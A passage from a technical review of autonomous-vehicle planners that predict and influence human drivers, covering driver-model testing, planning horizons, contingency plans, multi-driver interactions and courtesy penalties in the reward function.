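When the model did change lanes, it left a smaller safety margin than real drivers do. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would touch if both held their speed. The average values at the moment of crossing the line correspond to about 5 seconds for the real drivers and about 2 seconds for the model. A planner that relied on these predictions would expect other drivers to be more aggressive than they are and might hold back unnecessarily.

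Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the feature for closeness to other cars. Its shape is fixed, and only its weight is learned. When a real driver moves into a busy left lane, they enter the area the feature penalizes, and the model can fit this behavior only with a very small weight, as if the driver hardly minded being close to other cars. Because the simulated driver is then barely penalized for closeness but still penalized for moving over, it stays in its lane and runs into the truck ahead. More data from the same driver would not fix this. The researchers recommend replacing distance with something closer to what people perceive, such as time to collision.

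The model also planned only five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, ahead in the test. When a simulated driver closes on a truck at 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by only 1 m in that time, so the driver has little reason to brake or pull out until it is almost touching the truck. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge the short horizon and did not test a longer one. Some of the collisions may therefore be due to the horizon rather than the reward function, and the 40% figure is not an estimate of how a planner with a longer horizon would perform.

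### Designing a recorded-traffic test for yielding

Siebinga and colleagues' method for testing the model is more widely useful than the model's score. They first check whether the model picks the same manoeuvre as the person, and only then compare timing and distances. The order matters because an average position error can hide a collision, since a predicted path that clips a car in the next lane may be only a metre or so from the path the driver took.

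They also say that the largest acceptable error depends on the car's controller, so each team has to work it out. In the slip-road merge, the car needs 10 m of extra gap within 6 seconds, and the planner predicts that the rear driver will brake at 1 m/s². The least braking that opens the gap in time is 2 × 10/6², or 0.56 m/s². If the model overestimates braking by more than 0.44 m/s², the car will start merges it can't finish.

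The German test looked at drivers who chose to change lane, but a human-influencing planner depends on how the driver behind responds. To test how well the model predicts that response, a team can collect recorded cut-ins, give the model the path of the car that cut in, and compare the predicted braking of the driver behind with the real braking. The test should also include abandoned attempts. People tend to pull out when the driver behind looks likely to let them in and give up otherwise, so completed cut-ins alone would make drivers seem more willing to yield than they are.

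A driver model that predicts a single response to each situation will fail part of this test, however good its weights are. In *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, Siebinga (2024) searched the same motorway recordings for nearly identical scenes and found that drivers handled them differently. Behind a slow vehicle, some drivers changed lane and others braked by different amounts.

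### Two people, one merge

Overhead recordings show where cars went but not how the drivers used the pedals, and researchers can't choose the starting positions. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) avoided both problems by linking two simulators. In each of nine pairs, each person controlled the speed of a car approaching a point where two lanes became one. Neither had right of way, they couldn't see or hear each other, and they would collide if both held their speed. Each pair drove 11 combinations of starting position and speed, 10 times each.

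The starting situation largely decided who went first. In five of the ten unequal combinations, the same side went first every time in every pair. In the fitted model, a car's odds of going first roughly tripled with each extra metre by which it was due to arrive ahead. This is encouraging because a planner can measure positions and speeds but has to infer personality. However, the experiment excluded, by design, most of the close calls, where personality would matter more.

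The drivers also adjusted their speed in steps, holding the pedal steady until they made a decision and then holding it steady at a new level. So a driver may not react at all to a small change in the car's plan and then react a lot, whereas Sadigh's derivative assumes a gradual response.

This affects how the car should interpret the behaviour of a driver who hasn't braked yet. Suppose the rear driver in the slip-road merge waits one second and then slows down at 1 m/s². At the 2-second mark, they have slowed by only 1 m/s instead of the expected 2 m/s. The gap would still open in about 5.5 seconds, but a planner that treats slow braking as a refusal would call off the merge. If the planner waits another second before deciding, the car has to brake at 4.2 m/s² instead of 3.1 m/s² to stop before the end of the slip road.

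The pedal result needs checking in a more natural setting. Participants were told to keep their starting speed, and the steering wheel vibrated when they strayed from it, which may have encouraged them to leave the pedal alone.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, turned these observations into a different driver model. Each simulated driver has a plan and roughly predicts where the other car will be over the next few seconds, based on how it is moving. The driver uses both to estimate the risk of a collision, and changes the plan only when that risk passes a personal threshold. Both drivers do this at once, so neither just follows the other. The model reproduced who went first, the gaps they kept and how they used the pedals. Much of its design was based on the experiment it was tested on, so this result shows a good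 fit more than an independent confirmation.

de Roodt (2025), in *Modelling Human Driver Behaviour in Highway Lane Change Interactions*, a master's thesis, extended the model to steering and several vehicles and reports that it reproduced the main characteristics of recorded lane changes. Putting it into Sadigh's planner would take some work. A driver who ignores the car until a threshold and then suddenly replans has no useful derivative at the point that matters most, so the planner would have to try out a range of plans instead of following a slope.

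### Drivers learn what the car will do

All of these tests treat a driver's habits as fixed. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when people meet a human-influencing planner repeatedly. The car used the same leader–follower calculation as Sadigh's, with a reward for slowing the person down. Forty-five people took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Every participant met the car 12 times each on a motorway, at a junction and at a roundabout.

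The car's influence weakened with repeated encounters. By the last one, online participants passed it significantly more often than at first, and the ten drivers got significantly further along the road in all three settings. At the roundabout, online participants rarely yielded even at the start, so the car had little influence there to begin with. The drivers had practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores, so they were unlikely to be just getting better at the simulator. However, they earned points for making progress, which gave them more reason to work out how to get past the car than someone driving home would have.

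People can also learn that a car always gives way. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had people play 20 rounds of an online game in which they and an autonomous car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Participants earned more the sooner they got across. The cautious version of the car backed off whenever a person drove onto the bridge out of turn. Of the 18 people who met it, 16 took advantage at least once, and they tended to keep doing so. One explained that "the other car was completely submissive".

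If someone pushed in during a round, a second version retaliated afterwards by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds and sounding its horn. This worked in the game, where most of the people who tried pushing in stopped after a few rounds, but on a road it would mean deliberately holding up a driver and everyone behind them.

On a real road, a driver may never meet the same autonomous car twice, but may well meet others running the same software, and what they learn from one applies to the whole fleet. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for signs of this in recordings from Waymo's autonomous cars. They compared 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 m in front of human-driven vehicles. The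 difference remained when they compared only cases in which the vehicle behind was travelling at similar speeds (7.51 m against 9.25 m).

This fits the idea that drivers expect an autonomous car to make room, but there are other explanations. Vehicles that cut in front of the Waymo car were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for those that cut in front of human drivers. A faster vehicle pulls away after cutting in, so its driver can safely accept a smaller gap. However, gaps under 5 m were rarer in front of the Waymo car. The study doesn't follow drivers over time, so it can't show that their behaviour was learned. Still, it gives a planning team a reason to fit the driver model to how people behave around autonomous cars, not only around each other.

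### Keeping up with a driver who changes

Sadigh's planner can already assign probabilities to different driving styles, but it assumes that a driver's style never changes. Suppose the planner has assigned a 99% probability to a driver being attentive, and the driver then picks up a phone. If each new observation is three times as likely from a distracted driver as from an attentive one, the planner needs five observations before it rates distraction as more probable.

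If the planner instead allows a 5% chance that the driver's style changes between observations, it needs three observations. At two observations a second and 25 m/s, the car uses 25 m less of the slip road. But the planner's confidence in an ordinary driver's style can never get quite as high, so the car will sometimes wait when it could have gone.

The planner in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) estimates both the driver's current strategy and how the car's own behaviour will change that strategy later. A merge that works today might make the driver block the next one, so the planner scores a merge lower if it predicts that effect. Twenty people each drove 60 encounters with this planner, 60 with the original leader–follower version and 60 with a version that added random noise to the car's movements.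 The new planner kept slowing people down on the motorway and crossing first at the junction, while the other two lost their effect. At the junction it also had fewer collisions than either of them, but on the motorway it had about as many as the noisy version.

Participants found the new planner harder to predict than either alternative. The 2022 paper had made unpredictability an explicit aim, and one of its proposals rewards the car for keeping people unsure whether it aims to avoid a collision. In a test of a related method, a drone crossed the paths of 11 people on foot. When it switched at random between yielding early and yielding late, it had to back up less than a predictable drone. On a road, other people's safety depends partly on being able to tell what a car is about to do, and using unpredictability to preserve the car's influence makes that harder. The new planner is also much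 harder to compute, and Sagheb and colleagues expect designers to need approximations in complex settings.

### Predicting a range of responses

The planner can predict how likely each response is instead of predicting only the best one. The formula that Sadigh uses to learn the weights already gives these probabilities. In the cut-in example, they form a bell curve centred on the best response, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2(a+b)}$. For a cut-in of strength 5, the predicted braking is 3 ± 0.35 m/s² for an attentive driver and 1.33 ± 0.58 m/s² for a distracted one.

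The spread does not protect against assuming the wrong type of driver. Under the attentive model, the chance of a driver braking at 1.33 m/s² or less is about one in a million. The planner has to combine the spread with the probability of each driver type. Suppose the car needs 4 m of extra gap in two seconds, which requires the driver to brake at 2 m/s², and one driver in five is distracted. The chance of too little braking is then 18%, nearly all of it from distracted drivers.

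If the team allows a 1% chance of failure, the planner has to be more than 99% sure that the driver is attentive before it goes ahead. A gentle cut-in of strength 2 that gets the expected response roughly triples the odds, so a planner that starts at 80% would need three of them. That count is optimistic because it treats the three responses as independent evidence, and a driver who glances up once may brake for all three. A planner that treats responses as probabilistic therefore needs more time and more slip road, as well as extra computing to weigh many responses for every plan.

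### Measuring trust in the model

A list of driver types helps only if the real driver resembles one of them. A planner can guard against this by keeping a running estimate of how well the model has predicted the driver so far, an approach known as confidence-aware prediction. It adds one number, $\beta$, to the formula for the probability of a response:

$$P(u_H)\propto \exp(\beta R_H)$$

The higher $\beta$ is, the more closely the driver sticks to the best response, and when it is near zero the driver acts almost at random. The planner starts with a few candidate values of $\beta$ and updates their probabilities as it does for driver types.

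In the cut-in example, let the candidates be $\beta=1$, which is the model as it stands, and $\beta=0.05$, which means that the model is nearly useless for this driver. The planner initially gives $\beta=1$ a probability of 99%. It predicts that the driver will brake at 3 m/s², but the driver brakes at 1.33 m/s². This is more than 8,000 times as likely under $\beta=0.05$, so the probability of $\beta=1$ falls to about 1%. The prediction is still centred on 3 m/s², but its 95% range now runs from no braking at all to about 6 m/s², so a planner that needs the driver to brake at 2 m/s² can no longer rely on it.

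The main advantage is that the planner doesn't have to work out why the driver behaved unexpectedly. For the same reason, it can't determine what the driver will do instead, and the wide range will often make the car give way to somebody who was going to let it in. The estimate also depends on past behavior. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) includes a simulated test that exposes this weakness. The other driver slows down slightly, as a normal driver would, then turns aggressive after three seconds and closes the gap. Until then, every observation would have raised the planner's confidence in its model.

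### Assuming the worst

The remaining option is to plan for the worst response the driver could make. In the slip-road merge, the rear driver might speed up at 2 m/s² to keep the car out. This would shrink the gap by 9 m over a 3-second lane change, so the car would need an initial gap of 54 m instead of 45 m, but the available gap was 35 m. In steady traffic with gaps of that size, the car would never merge. If other drivers behave like Cooper and colleagues' players, they would soon learn to exploit the car's caution.

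A team can relax the assumption by ruling out responses that people almost never make, but it then needs data showing that those responses are rare. To show that no more than one driver in 1,000 exceeds a limit, the team again needs about 3,000 drivers who all stay within it.

The car can also use the two kinds of prediction for different purposes. It can start edging over because the driver will probably yield, as long as it could still stop or return to its lane if the driver did the worst thing possible. In the merge, the car can do this at 2 seconds but hardly at 4.5 seconds. The safety filter enforces that limit whatever the driver model predicts.

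## Planning further ahead and for several drivers

When a car starts a manoeuvre that it can still safely abandon, its planner must predict how long that will remain possible. In overtaking, this can depend on events 10 seconds ahead.

Suppose an autonomous car at 30 m/s comes up behind a human-driven car at 25 m/s, and the overtaking lane ends in 400 m. To get from 25 m behind the other car to 25 m ahead, measured between front bumpers, the autonomous car has to gain 50 m. With a speed advantage of 5 m/s, this takes 10 seconds and 300 m of road. But if the other driver speeds up to 30 m/s when the cars are level, as some drivers do, the autonomous car will still be alongside when the lane ends.

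A planner with a 2-second horizon predicts that its car will gain 10 m on the other car and still be 15 m behind. It counts the penalty for changing lane but not the benefit of the open road ahead of the other car, so it may never pull out. If its reward for speed is high enough, it may pull out to avoid braking, but without taking the end of the lane into account.

The early human-influencing planners had even shorter horizons. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) used Sadigh's planner with a horizon of five steps. The short-range planner in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues) is similar to Sadigh's and plans five steps of 0.1 seconds. In that half second, the overtaking car gains 2.5 m. Half a second can be enough for a cut-in if every small move towards the other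 lane improves the score, but an overtake often has to lower the score before raising it.

A horizon can also be too long. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning (training software by trial and error to earn a high reward), gives examples of both mistakes. A car with a very short horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. If the horizon is very long, the car may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for busy junctions miles ahead, which can provoke road rage.

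### Why a longer horizon is hard to add

Computation is the most obvious obstacle. With two controls per step, a plan of five 0.1-second steps has 10 numbers to choose, and a 10-second plan has 200. The table of second derivatives in the driver's problem grows from 100 entries to 40,000, and a general-purpose method for solving the equations takes about 8,000 times as much computation. A specialised solver can reduce this greatly, because each step depends directly only on the one before. But a longer plan also has more local optima, such as passing on the left, passing on the right or staying behind, and the planner has to search around each of them. At 30 m/s, the car travels 15 m during a half-second calculation.

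Fisac and colleagues extended the short-range planner to look 2 seconds ahead and started its search from several different paths, with each car steering fully left, fully right or straight on. This version could not run in real time, and they found longer horizons intractable.

Prediction errors also build up. If the planner is wrong about another driver's acceleration by a constant 0.3 m/s², its position forecast is off by 4 cm after half a second, 0.6 m after 2 seconds and 15 m after 10 seconds. Replanning corrects the forecast, but the decision to pull out depends on the first one. *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* (2020) warns against a very long horizon for a related reason. Its planner simplifies what the other drivers will do after the first step, and a very long horizon makes the decision depend mostly on the period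 when that simplification is least believable.

The third obstacle is that Sadigh's planner assumes the driver can foresee the car's whole plan. Over 10 seconds, this would mean that as the car starts to pull out, the driver already knows where it will move back in and is adjusting to that.

This assumption caused problems for the 2-second planner in an overtaking test. The car accelerated towards a simulated driver because it predicted that the driver would speed up to avoid a collision. Even when the simulated driver knew the car's plan, the car ended up stuck behind. When Fisac and colleagues replaced that driver with one who held a steady 24 m/s, the car had to brake abruptly. Replanning did not help because, at every step, the planner again predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second.

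*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) makes a similar criticism of Sadigh's formulation. In a merge where the car's reward depends only on its own progress and on avoiding collisions, the formulation picks the same plan as a purely selfish planner, unless the driver's best response would cause a collision. The paper acknowledges that the formulation works well when the car's reward includes the behaviour it is meant to produce in the person, such as slowing down. With the merge reward, a longer horizon would not make the car more considerate, because that reward includes no penalty for hindering the other driver.

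### A long, rough game and a short, detailed plan

Fisac and colleagues' solution divides the work between two planners. A strategic planner treats the next 5 seconds as a game and solves it using very simple car models. A tactical planner then computes half a second of driving with a detailed car model, using the strategic planner's result to choose where the car should be at the end of that half second.

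The strategic planner uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last half-second step of the game. It first lays a grid over the possible positions and speeds. For every point on the grid, it computes the probability of each driver response to each action by the car, and stores the expected score of the car's best action. It then goes back one step and does the same, adding the stored score of the point each action leads to. After 10 rounds, it has stored the expected score over the next 5 seconds from every starting point.

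The tactical planner adds that stored score, $V$, to the end of its own calculation:

$$R_R=\sum_{t=0}^{M} r_R(x_t,u_R^t,u_H^t)+V(x_M)$$

Here $M$ is the last step of the short plan and $x_M$ is the situation at that point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overtaking car loses 1 point in the next half second if it starts to pull out and none if it stays behind. A planner that looks only half a second ahead would keep it behind. If the table adds 6 points for a car that has begun to pull out and 2 for one that hasn't, the totals are 5 and 2, so the car starts to pull out. If the lane ended too soon, the first value would be lower and the car would stay behind. The table covers the whole grid, so it can also help the tactical planner avoid a poor local optimum.

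In the long game, the modelled driver doesn't have to know the car's path several seconds ahead. At each half-second step, the driver responds to what the car is doing now, and then both choose again. However, the driver's score at each step includes how the rest of the game is likely to go, so the model assumes a good deal of strategic reasoning. Fisac and colleagues consider this reasonable for the next few seconds of traffic. Sadigh avoided the full game, arguing that people don't solve games in everyday tasks.

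To keep the table small, the strategic planner leaves out most of the physics. Describing both cars fully takes eight numbers, and a grid with 20 values for each would have 25.6 billion points. The simpler of the two versions uses three: the distance between the cars along the road, the autonomous car's position across it, and the difference in speed. It assumes that the human driver stays in the left lane, and its grid has 73,831 points. The other version adds the human driver's position across the road and has 226,800, on a coarser grid. Both assume a straight road and a car that can reach any sideways speed up to a limit within one step. (The paper prints the limit as 2.5 m/s², but it must mean 2.5 m/s, which moves a car across a lane in the stated 1.5 seconds.)

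The researchers compared these versions with the tactical planner alone on a simulated two-lane motorway. The autonomous car had a target speed slightly above the human driver's and a preference for being in front. Both the car and the human driver preferred the left lane.

| Scenario | Half-second planner alone | With the 5-second game |
|---|---|---|
| Merge left, starting ahead | Merged slowly | Merged quickly |
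| Merge left, starting behind | Overtook but did not merge | Overtook and merged in front |
| Overtake, starting in the same lane | Accelerated, then braked and stayed behind | Moved right, overtook and moved back left |

In the overtake, the simpler version reached 39.94 m/s, almost 5 m/s above its target speed. The version that allowed the human driver to change lanes drove up close behind them first, because it predicted that they might move over. When they didn't, it overtook them. This is useful long-range planning, but it is also tailgating, which the reward function did not discourage enough.

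The derivative that measures the car's influence on the driver caused problems here too. When the researchers put it back into the tactical planner, the car in the harder merge tried to move over before it had passed the human driver, and the two cars collided. The researchers also varied $\beta$, the number from the confidence calculation that sets how closely the modelled driver sticks to the best response. The car overtook with $\beta$ at 1 and stayed behind with $\beta$ below 0.3. A planner that tracks its confidence in the driver model could therefore switch tables and give up an overtake when the driver behaves unexpectedly.

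This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments with people. The human driver was simulated, planned its own path and knew exactly where the autonomous car would go in the next half second. The paper describes individual case studies, so it gives no success or collision rates. Its strongest result is the comparison with the 2-second planner, which suggests that looking further ahead is not enough if the model of the interaction is wrong. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interaction model, because 2 seconds is much shorter than 5.

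The paper also gives no run times in seconds for the long game, which the researchers computed in advance. Looking up a value while driving is fast, and the researchers expect parallel hardware to let the car solve the game on board. Until then, a team needs a table for every kind of situation the car might meet. Since the values depend on the driver's reward function, five types of driver and ten road layouts would need 50 tables.

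A five-second horizon is also too short for the overtake at the start of this section, because the car would only just have drawn level by then and the game leaves out whatever happens after its last step. Extending the horizon to 10 seconds doubles the number of steps, which only doubles the computation as long as the same grid still covers the distances involved. Adding another variable increases the computation far more. With any finite horizon, the safety filter still has to check that the car can stay safe afterwards.

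### Keeping a second plan ready

A contingency plan, which engineers also call a tree-shaped plan, begins with a stretch of driving that suits every response by the other driver that the planner accounts for. It then branches according to what that driver does.

In the overtake, the shared part could last 5 seconds, until the cars are level. At that point 250 m of lane remains, or 8.3 seconds at 30 m/s, and the autonomous car still has to gain 25 m, so it must be at least 3 m/s faster than the human driver to finish in time. One branch continues the overtake if the car is that much faster, and the other drops back. If the human driver has sped up to 30 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² puts the autonomous car 20 m behind in about 3.7 seconds and uses about 90 m of road. The car can therefore wait about another 5 seconds before braking, although that would leave no margin.

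Ordinary replanning would also let the car change its plan, but it doesn't ensure that a good alternative remains. Suppose that completing the overtake gains 6 points, dropping back loses 2, and four in five drivers hold their speed. Pulling out is then worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2, or 4.4 points, compared with 0 for staying behind. If another vehicle has filled the space the car would drop back into, and a failed overtake therefore loses 50 points, pulling out is worth −5.2 and the car should stay behind. A planner that considers only the most probable response gives pulling out 6 points in both cases.

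The main design choice is when the branches divide, which should depend on how quickly the car can distinguish a driver who will hold their speed from one who will speed up. If the branches divide early, the plan relies on identifying the driver's intention before there is much evidence of it. Dividing them later makes the car more cautious, because the shared part of the plan has to suit both kinds of driver for longer. The drivers in the coupled simulator held the pedal steady and then changed it in steps, so there may be nothing to detect for the first second or more.

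The number of branches in a tree grows quickly with the number of division points and drivers. If one driver can respond in two ways at each of three division points, the tree has eight branches. With two such drivers, it has 64. A practical planner keeps a few branches that would require different actions from the car and merges the rest. Dropping an improbable branch is dangerous if it is the one in which the car needs to brake.

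The strategic table already includes something similar, because its values assume that the car can choose again at every step. This let Fisac and colleagues' car close up behind the human driver first and go around later. The table covers every response on its grid but uses very simple cars, while a tree can use the detailed car model throughout but covers only the responses its designers include. Mustafa and colleagues' planner also weighs several possible responses. To compare planners like these, a team needs to know how long each takes to compute a plan on the car's own hardware, both on average and in the slowest cases.

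### Several drivers who react to each other

A third driver can fill the space behind the overtaking car. In dense traffic, each driver reacts to several vehicles at once, including some that are reacting to them.

Return to the car merging from the slip road. The rear driver in the next lane can make room by braking or by moving left. A driver already in the left lane can hold their speed or ease off to let the rear driver in. With invented rewards, and the rear driver's score first, their choices look like this:

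| | Left-lane driver holds speed | Left-lane driver eases off |
|---|---|---|
| **Rear driver brakes** | −2, 0 | −2, −1 |
| **Rear driver moves left** | −10, −10 | −1, −1 |

There are two equilibria. In one, the rear driver brakes and the left-lane driver holds their speed. In the other, the rear driver moves left and the left-lane driver slows down. Either outcome makes room for the autonomous car to merge. But if the rear driver moves left while the left-lane driver holds their speed, the merge causes a crash between those two drivers that doesn't involve the autonomous car.

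A faster computer could find both equilibria but not determine which one the drivers will choose, so this is a modelling problem as well as a computing one. Treating the autonomous car as the leader doesn't settle the order of the two human drivers. If the planner assumes that the rear driver goes before the left-lane driver, it predicts that the rear driver will move left, but with the order reversed it predicts that the rear driver will brake. The prediction therefore depends on the designer's assumption, and only recordings of real drivers in such situations can show whether that assumption is right.

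A common shortcut is to model one driver's response and treat everyone else's path as fixed. If the planner assumes that the left-lane driver will keep a constant speed, it always predicts that the rear driver will brake, so it leaves out the lane change and any risk that creates.

The shortcut also fails when everyone stays in lane. Suppose the rear driver slows down at 1 m/s² for 4.5 seconds to let the car in, and another driver is following 20 m behind. If the follower brakes the same way but 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by 4.5 m/s × 1.5 s, or about 7 m. If the follower is looking at a phone and brakes 3 seconds later, it shrinks by 13.5 m. The remaining gap is 6.5 m, which a car travelling at 20.5 m/s covers in about a third of a second.

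A planner that assumes the follower stays at 25 m/s makes a different error. It predicts that the follower will hit the rear driver after 6.7 seconds, so it may reject a merge that an attentive follower would have handled easily. If the planner only scores collisions that involve the autonomous car, it ignores the follower and scores the merge the same whatever the distance between the two human drivers.

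Lazar and colleagues used this shortcut on a simulated two-lane road with 20 vehicles. They aimed to fit more traffic on the road by gathering autonomous cars into platoons, groups that drive close together. To clear a lane, an autonomous car would move in front of a human-driven one and slow down until the driver changed lanes. Each autonomous car modelled its influence on one human driver and treated all other vehicles, including the other autonomous cars, as fixed. The researchers set this limit to reduce the computation, but the simulations still used four processors and up to 36 GB of memory, and covered only 200 time steps.

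With 4 m cars, human drivers 30 m apart and platoon members 11 m apart, reordering the traffic could increase the road's capacity by at most about 20%. In the simulations, capacity came close to the theoretical best when the share of autonomous cars was small, but was closer to the capacity with no influence when the share was large. Lazar and colleagues attribute this shortfall to planning for one car at a time and considering only one other car, though longer runs might also have reduced it. The simulated drivers had the same reward function, and the measure was capacity, so the result doesn't show how often this simplified planning causes hard braking or near-misses further back.

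Solving the whole game on a grid is not a realistic alternative. In Fisac and colleagues' larger version, the grid has 75 values for each human driver's distance, 12 for position across the road and 21 for speed. A second human driver would therefore multiply the grid's size by 18,900, from 226,800 points to about 4.3 billion, and a third would bring it to about 81 trillion. The researchers say extending the game to more vehicles is fairly straightforward in theory, but they limited their work to pairs because of this growth.

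A learned model can avoid the grid. *Deep Interactive Motion Prediction and Planning* (2022) describes a neural network that steers one vehicle, given the map and the state of the vehicles around it. The planner gives the network the autonomous car's planned movements and uses it to predict how all the surrounding vehicles will respond. Training uses a model of the car's motion to simulate the predicted paths, then adjusts the network to bring them closer to recorded ones. The network can run once per vehicle at each step, so computation should grow roughly in proportion to the number of vehicles. It also doesn't need a rule for choosing between equilibria, because it imitates what drivers did in the recordings.

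A network trained by imitation can overestimate how much the autonomous car influences other drivers. In ordinary recordings, drivers often pull out because somebody has already begun to make room. The network can learn that the two events go together without learning which caused which, and then predict that drivers will make room whenever the autonomous car pulls out. The paper reports that its network learned to drive while interacting with its surroundings and that the planner produced interactive behaviour. A team can check the forecasts of influence by extending the recorded-traffic test for yielding to the drivers further back.

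A team that can't yet model every driver can still improve the one-driver planner. For each plan that scores well, the team can simulate the followers with a car-following formula, using both short and long reaction times, and compute how hard each would have to brake. In the example above, this check takes two extra simulations per follower and would identify the driver who ends up with 6.5 m. The check doesn't solve the problem of two drivers choosing between equilibria, so the team should also reject plans that are safe only if two other drivers happen to coordinate.

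## Setting limits on how the car may influence others

Simulating the drivers behind the car shows how hard they would have to brake, but the team still has to decide how much braking the car may cause. The team should set this limit before testing starts, because a test can only check the car against existing requirements.

Suppose an autonomous car can cut into a lane now or wait 4 seconds for a larger gap. If it cuts in, the driver behind has to brake at 3 m/s². The car's reward function adds a point for each second saved and subtracts 100 for a collision. The planner predicts that the driver will brake, so cutting in scores 4 points more than waiting, and the car cuts in every time. A test that measures only collisions and journey times will count each merge as a success. A better driver model can make the problem worse, because more precise predictions can let the planner leave less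 room for the same risk of a crash.

In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) call a car selfish if it is designed to optimise only its own safety and driving quality. They argue that selfishness did little harm while planners predicted what people would do and kept out of their way, but became a problem with planners like Sadigh's, which cut people off or inch into a junction to go first. A team that discovers this problem late in testing has to change the reward function. The planner then picks different manoeuvres, so many of the earlier test results no longer apply.

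### Four kinds of influence

Signalling an intention is the mildest kind of influence. A car that indicates and drifts towards the lane line shows other drivers where it is about to go, and they can safely ignore the signal.

Claiming a gap means moving over far enough that the driver behind has to make room. People do this whenever they merge in heavy traffic, and Sadigh uses it as her everyday example of influence.

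Probing a driver means acting to learn about them, as the car did when it braked in front of participants to find out whether they were paying attention. The driver has to deal with a manoeuvre that the car may not have needed for its journey.

When a car steers a driver towards an outcome they did not choose, that driver's behaviour becomes the planner's goal, as when Sadigh's car blocked two lanes to move someone into the third. Sadigh also applies the idea to whole road networks. In one scheme, a ride service prices its autonomous cars to minimise total delay, given that human drivers will all take their quickest route. Because this scheme doesn't make anyone brake, the question it raises is more about who benefits than about safety.

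A drift towards the lane line could belong to any of the four. A reviewer can often tell them apart by reading the car's reward function. Probing appears there as a bonus for gaining information, and steering as a term for the other driver's speed or position. This check can miss cases, since a car rewarded only for its own progress may still block a lane if that gets it to its destination sooner.

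### Putting a price on inconvenience

Sun and colleagues' solution is to charge the car for the trouble it causes. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and give the car the total cost

$$C_R=C_{\text{self}}+\lambda_c\,\max\{0,\;C_H-C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

Here $C_{\text{self}}$ is the selfish cost, $C_H$ is the human driver's cost under the car's plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is what the driver's cost would have been in a reference situation. The weight $\lambda_c$ sets how much the difference matters. Subtracting the reference cost avoids penalizing the car for delays it didn't cause, such as a red light. The maximum gives the car no reward for leaving the driver better off than in the reference situation. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

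The choice of reference situation can reverse the car's decision. In one simulation, a human driver wants to turn right onto a road where the autonomous car is approaching from the left.

| Reference situation | What the driver would do in it | What the courteous car does |
|---|---|---|
| The car isn't there | Turn at once | Slows down and lets the driver go |
| The car does everything it can to help | Turn at once | Slows down and lets the driver go |
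| The car carries on as before | Slow down | Goes first |

Traffic on the main road usually has priority, so the "carries on as before" version is closest to what drivers expect. But the planner recalculates every 0.1 seconds, so once the car has started to cut in, carrying on as before means continuing to cut in. A car that moves over gradually might therefore be penalized very little for cutting in.

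In the lane-change simulations, a selfish car merged with a small gap in front of the human driver, who braked. With a higher courtesy weight, the car left a larger gap, and with the highest weight, the driver could hold their speed. When the driver started out slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind them. The human drivers in these tests were simulated, and the planner looked only one second ahead.

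In the one-number cut-in example, an attentive driver who responds as well as possible to a cut-in of strength $u_R$ has a cost of $0.48u_R^2$, compared with zero when there is no cut-in. Adding the courtesy term changes the car's best choice to $u_R=3/(0.6+0.96\lambda_c)$, so a larger weight $\lambda_c$ makes the cut-in weaker.

| Courtesy weight $\lambda_c$ | Strength of cut-in | Driver's braking |
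|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 m/s² |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.2 m/s² |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 m/s² |

The braking shrinks but never reaches zero. A courtesy weight sets a price, and a car in enough of a hurry will pay it.

The penalty also depends on the driver model. For a cut-in of strength 5, it is 12 with an attentive driver but only 5.3 with a distracted one, because the model represents distraction as caring less about closeness. The planner would therefore receive less than half the penalty for cutting in front of somebody on the phone, who is in more danger.

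### Are human drivers courteous?

Sun and colleagues also tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They took 153 left lane changes from NGSIM, a set of camera recordings of US motorways, and used inverse reinforcement learning on 100 of them to fit two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without. They then used each function to plan the other 53 lane changes. The paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

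Testing on separate recordings matters because a model with an extra term can always fit its training data at least as well as the same model without it. But the result doesn't show that people leave room out of consideration for others, since a driver worried only about being hit from behind would leave room too. The fitted courtesy weight also can't be read as a measure of how considerate people are, because adding the courtesy term cut the weight on speed to about a hundredth of its former value and raised the weight on smooth acceleration more than a hundredfold.

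Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the weight is difficult to set and that copying human drivers may not produce the behaviour we want from a car. Their planner was also courteous to only one person. When a third vehicle followed the autonomous car on a partly blocked road, the car reversed to hold that vehicle back until the human driver had passed, so courtesy to one driver led it to influence another. Sun and colleagues doubt that this manoeuvre is practical on a real road.

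### Hard limits and traffic rules

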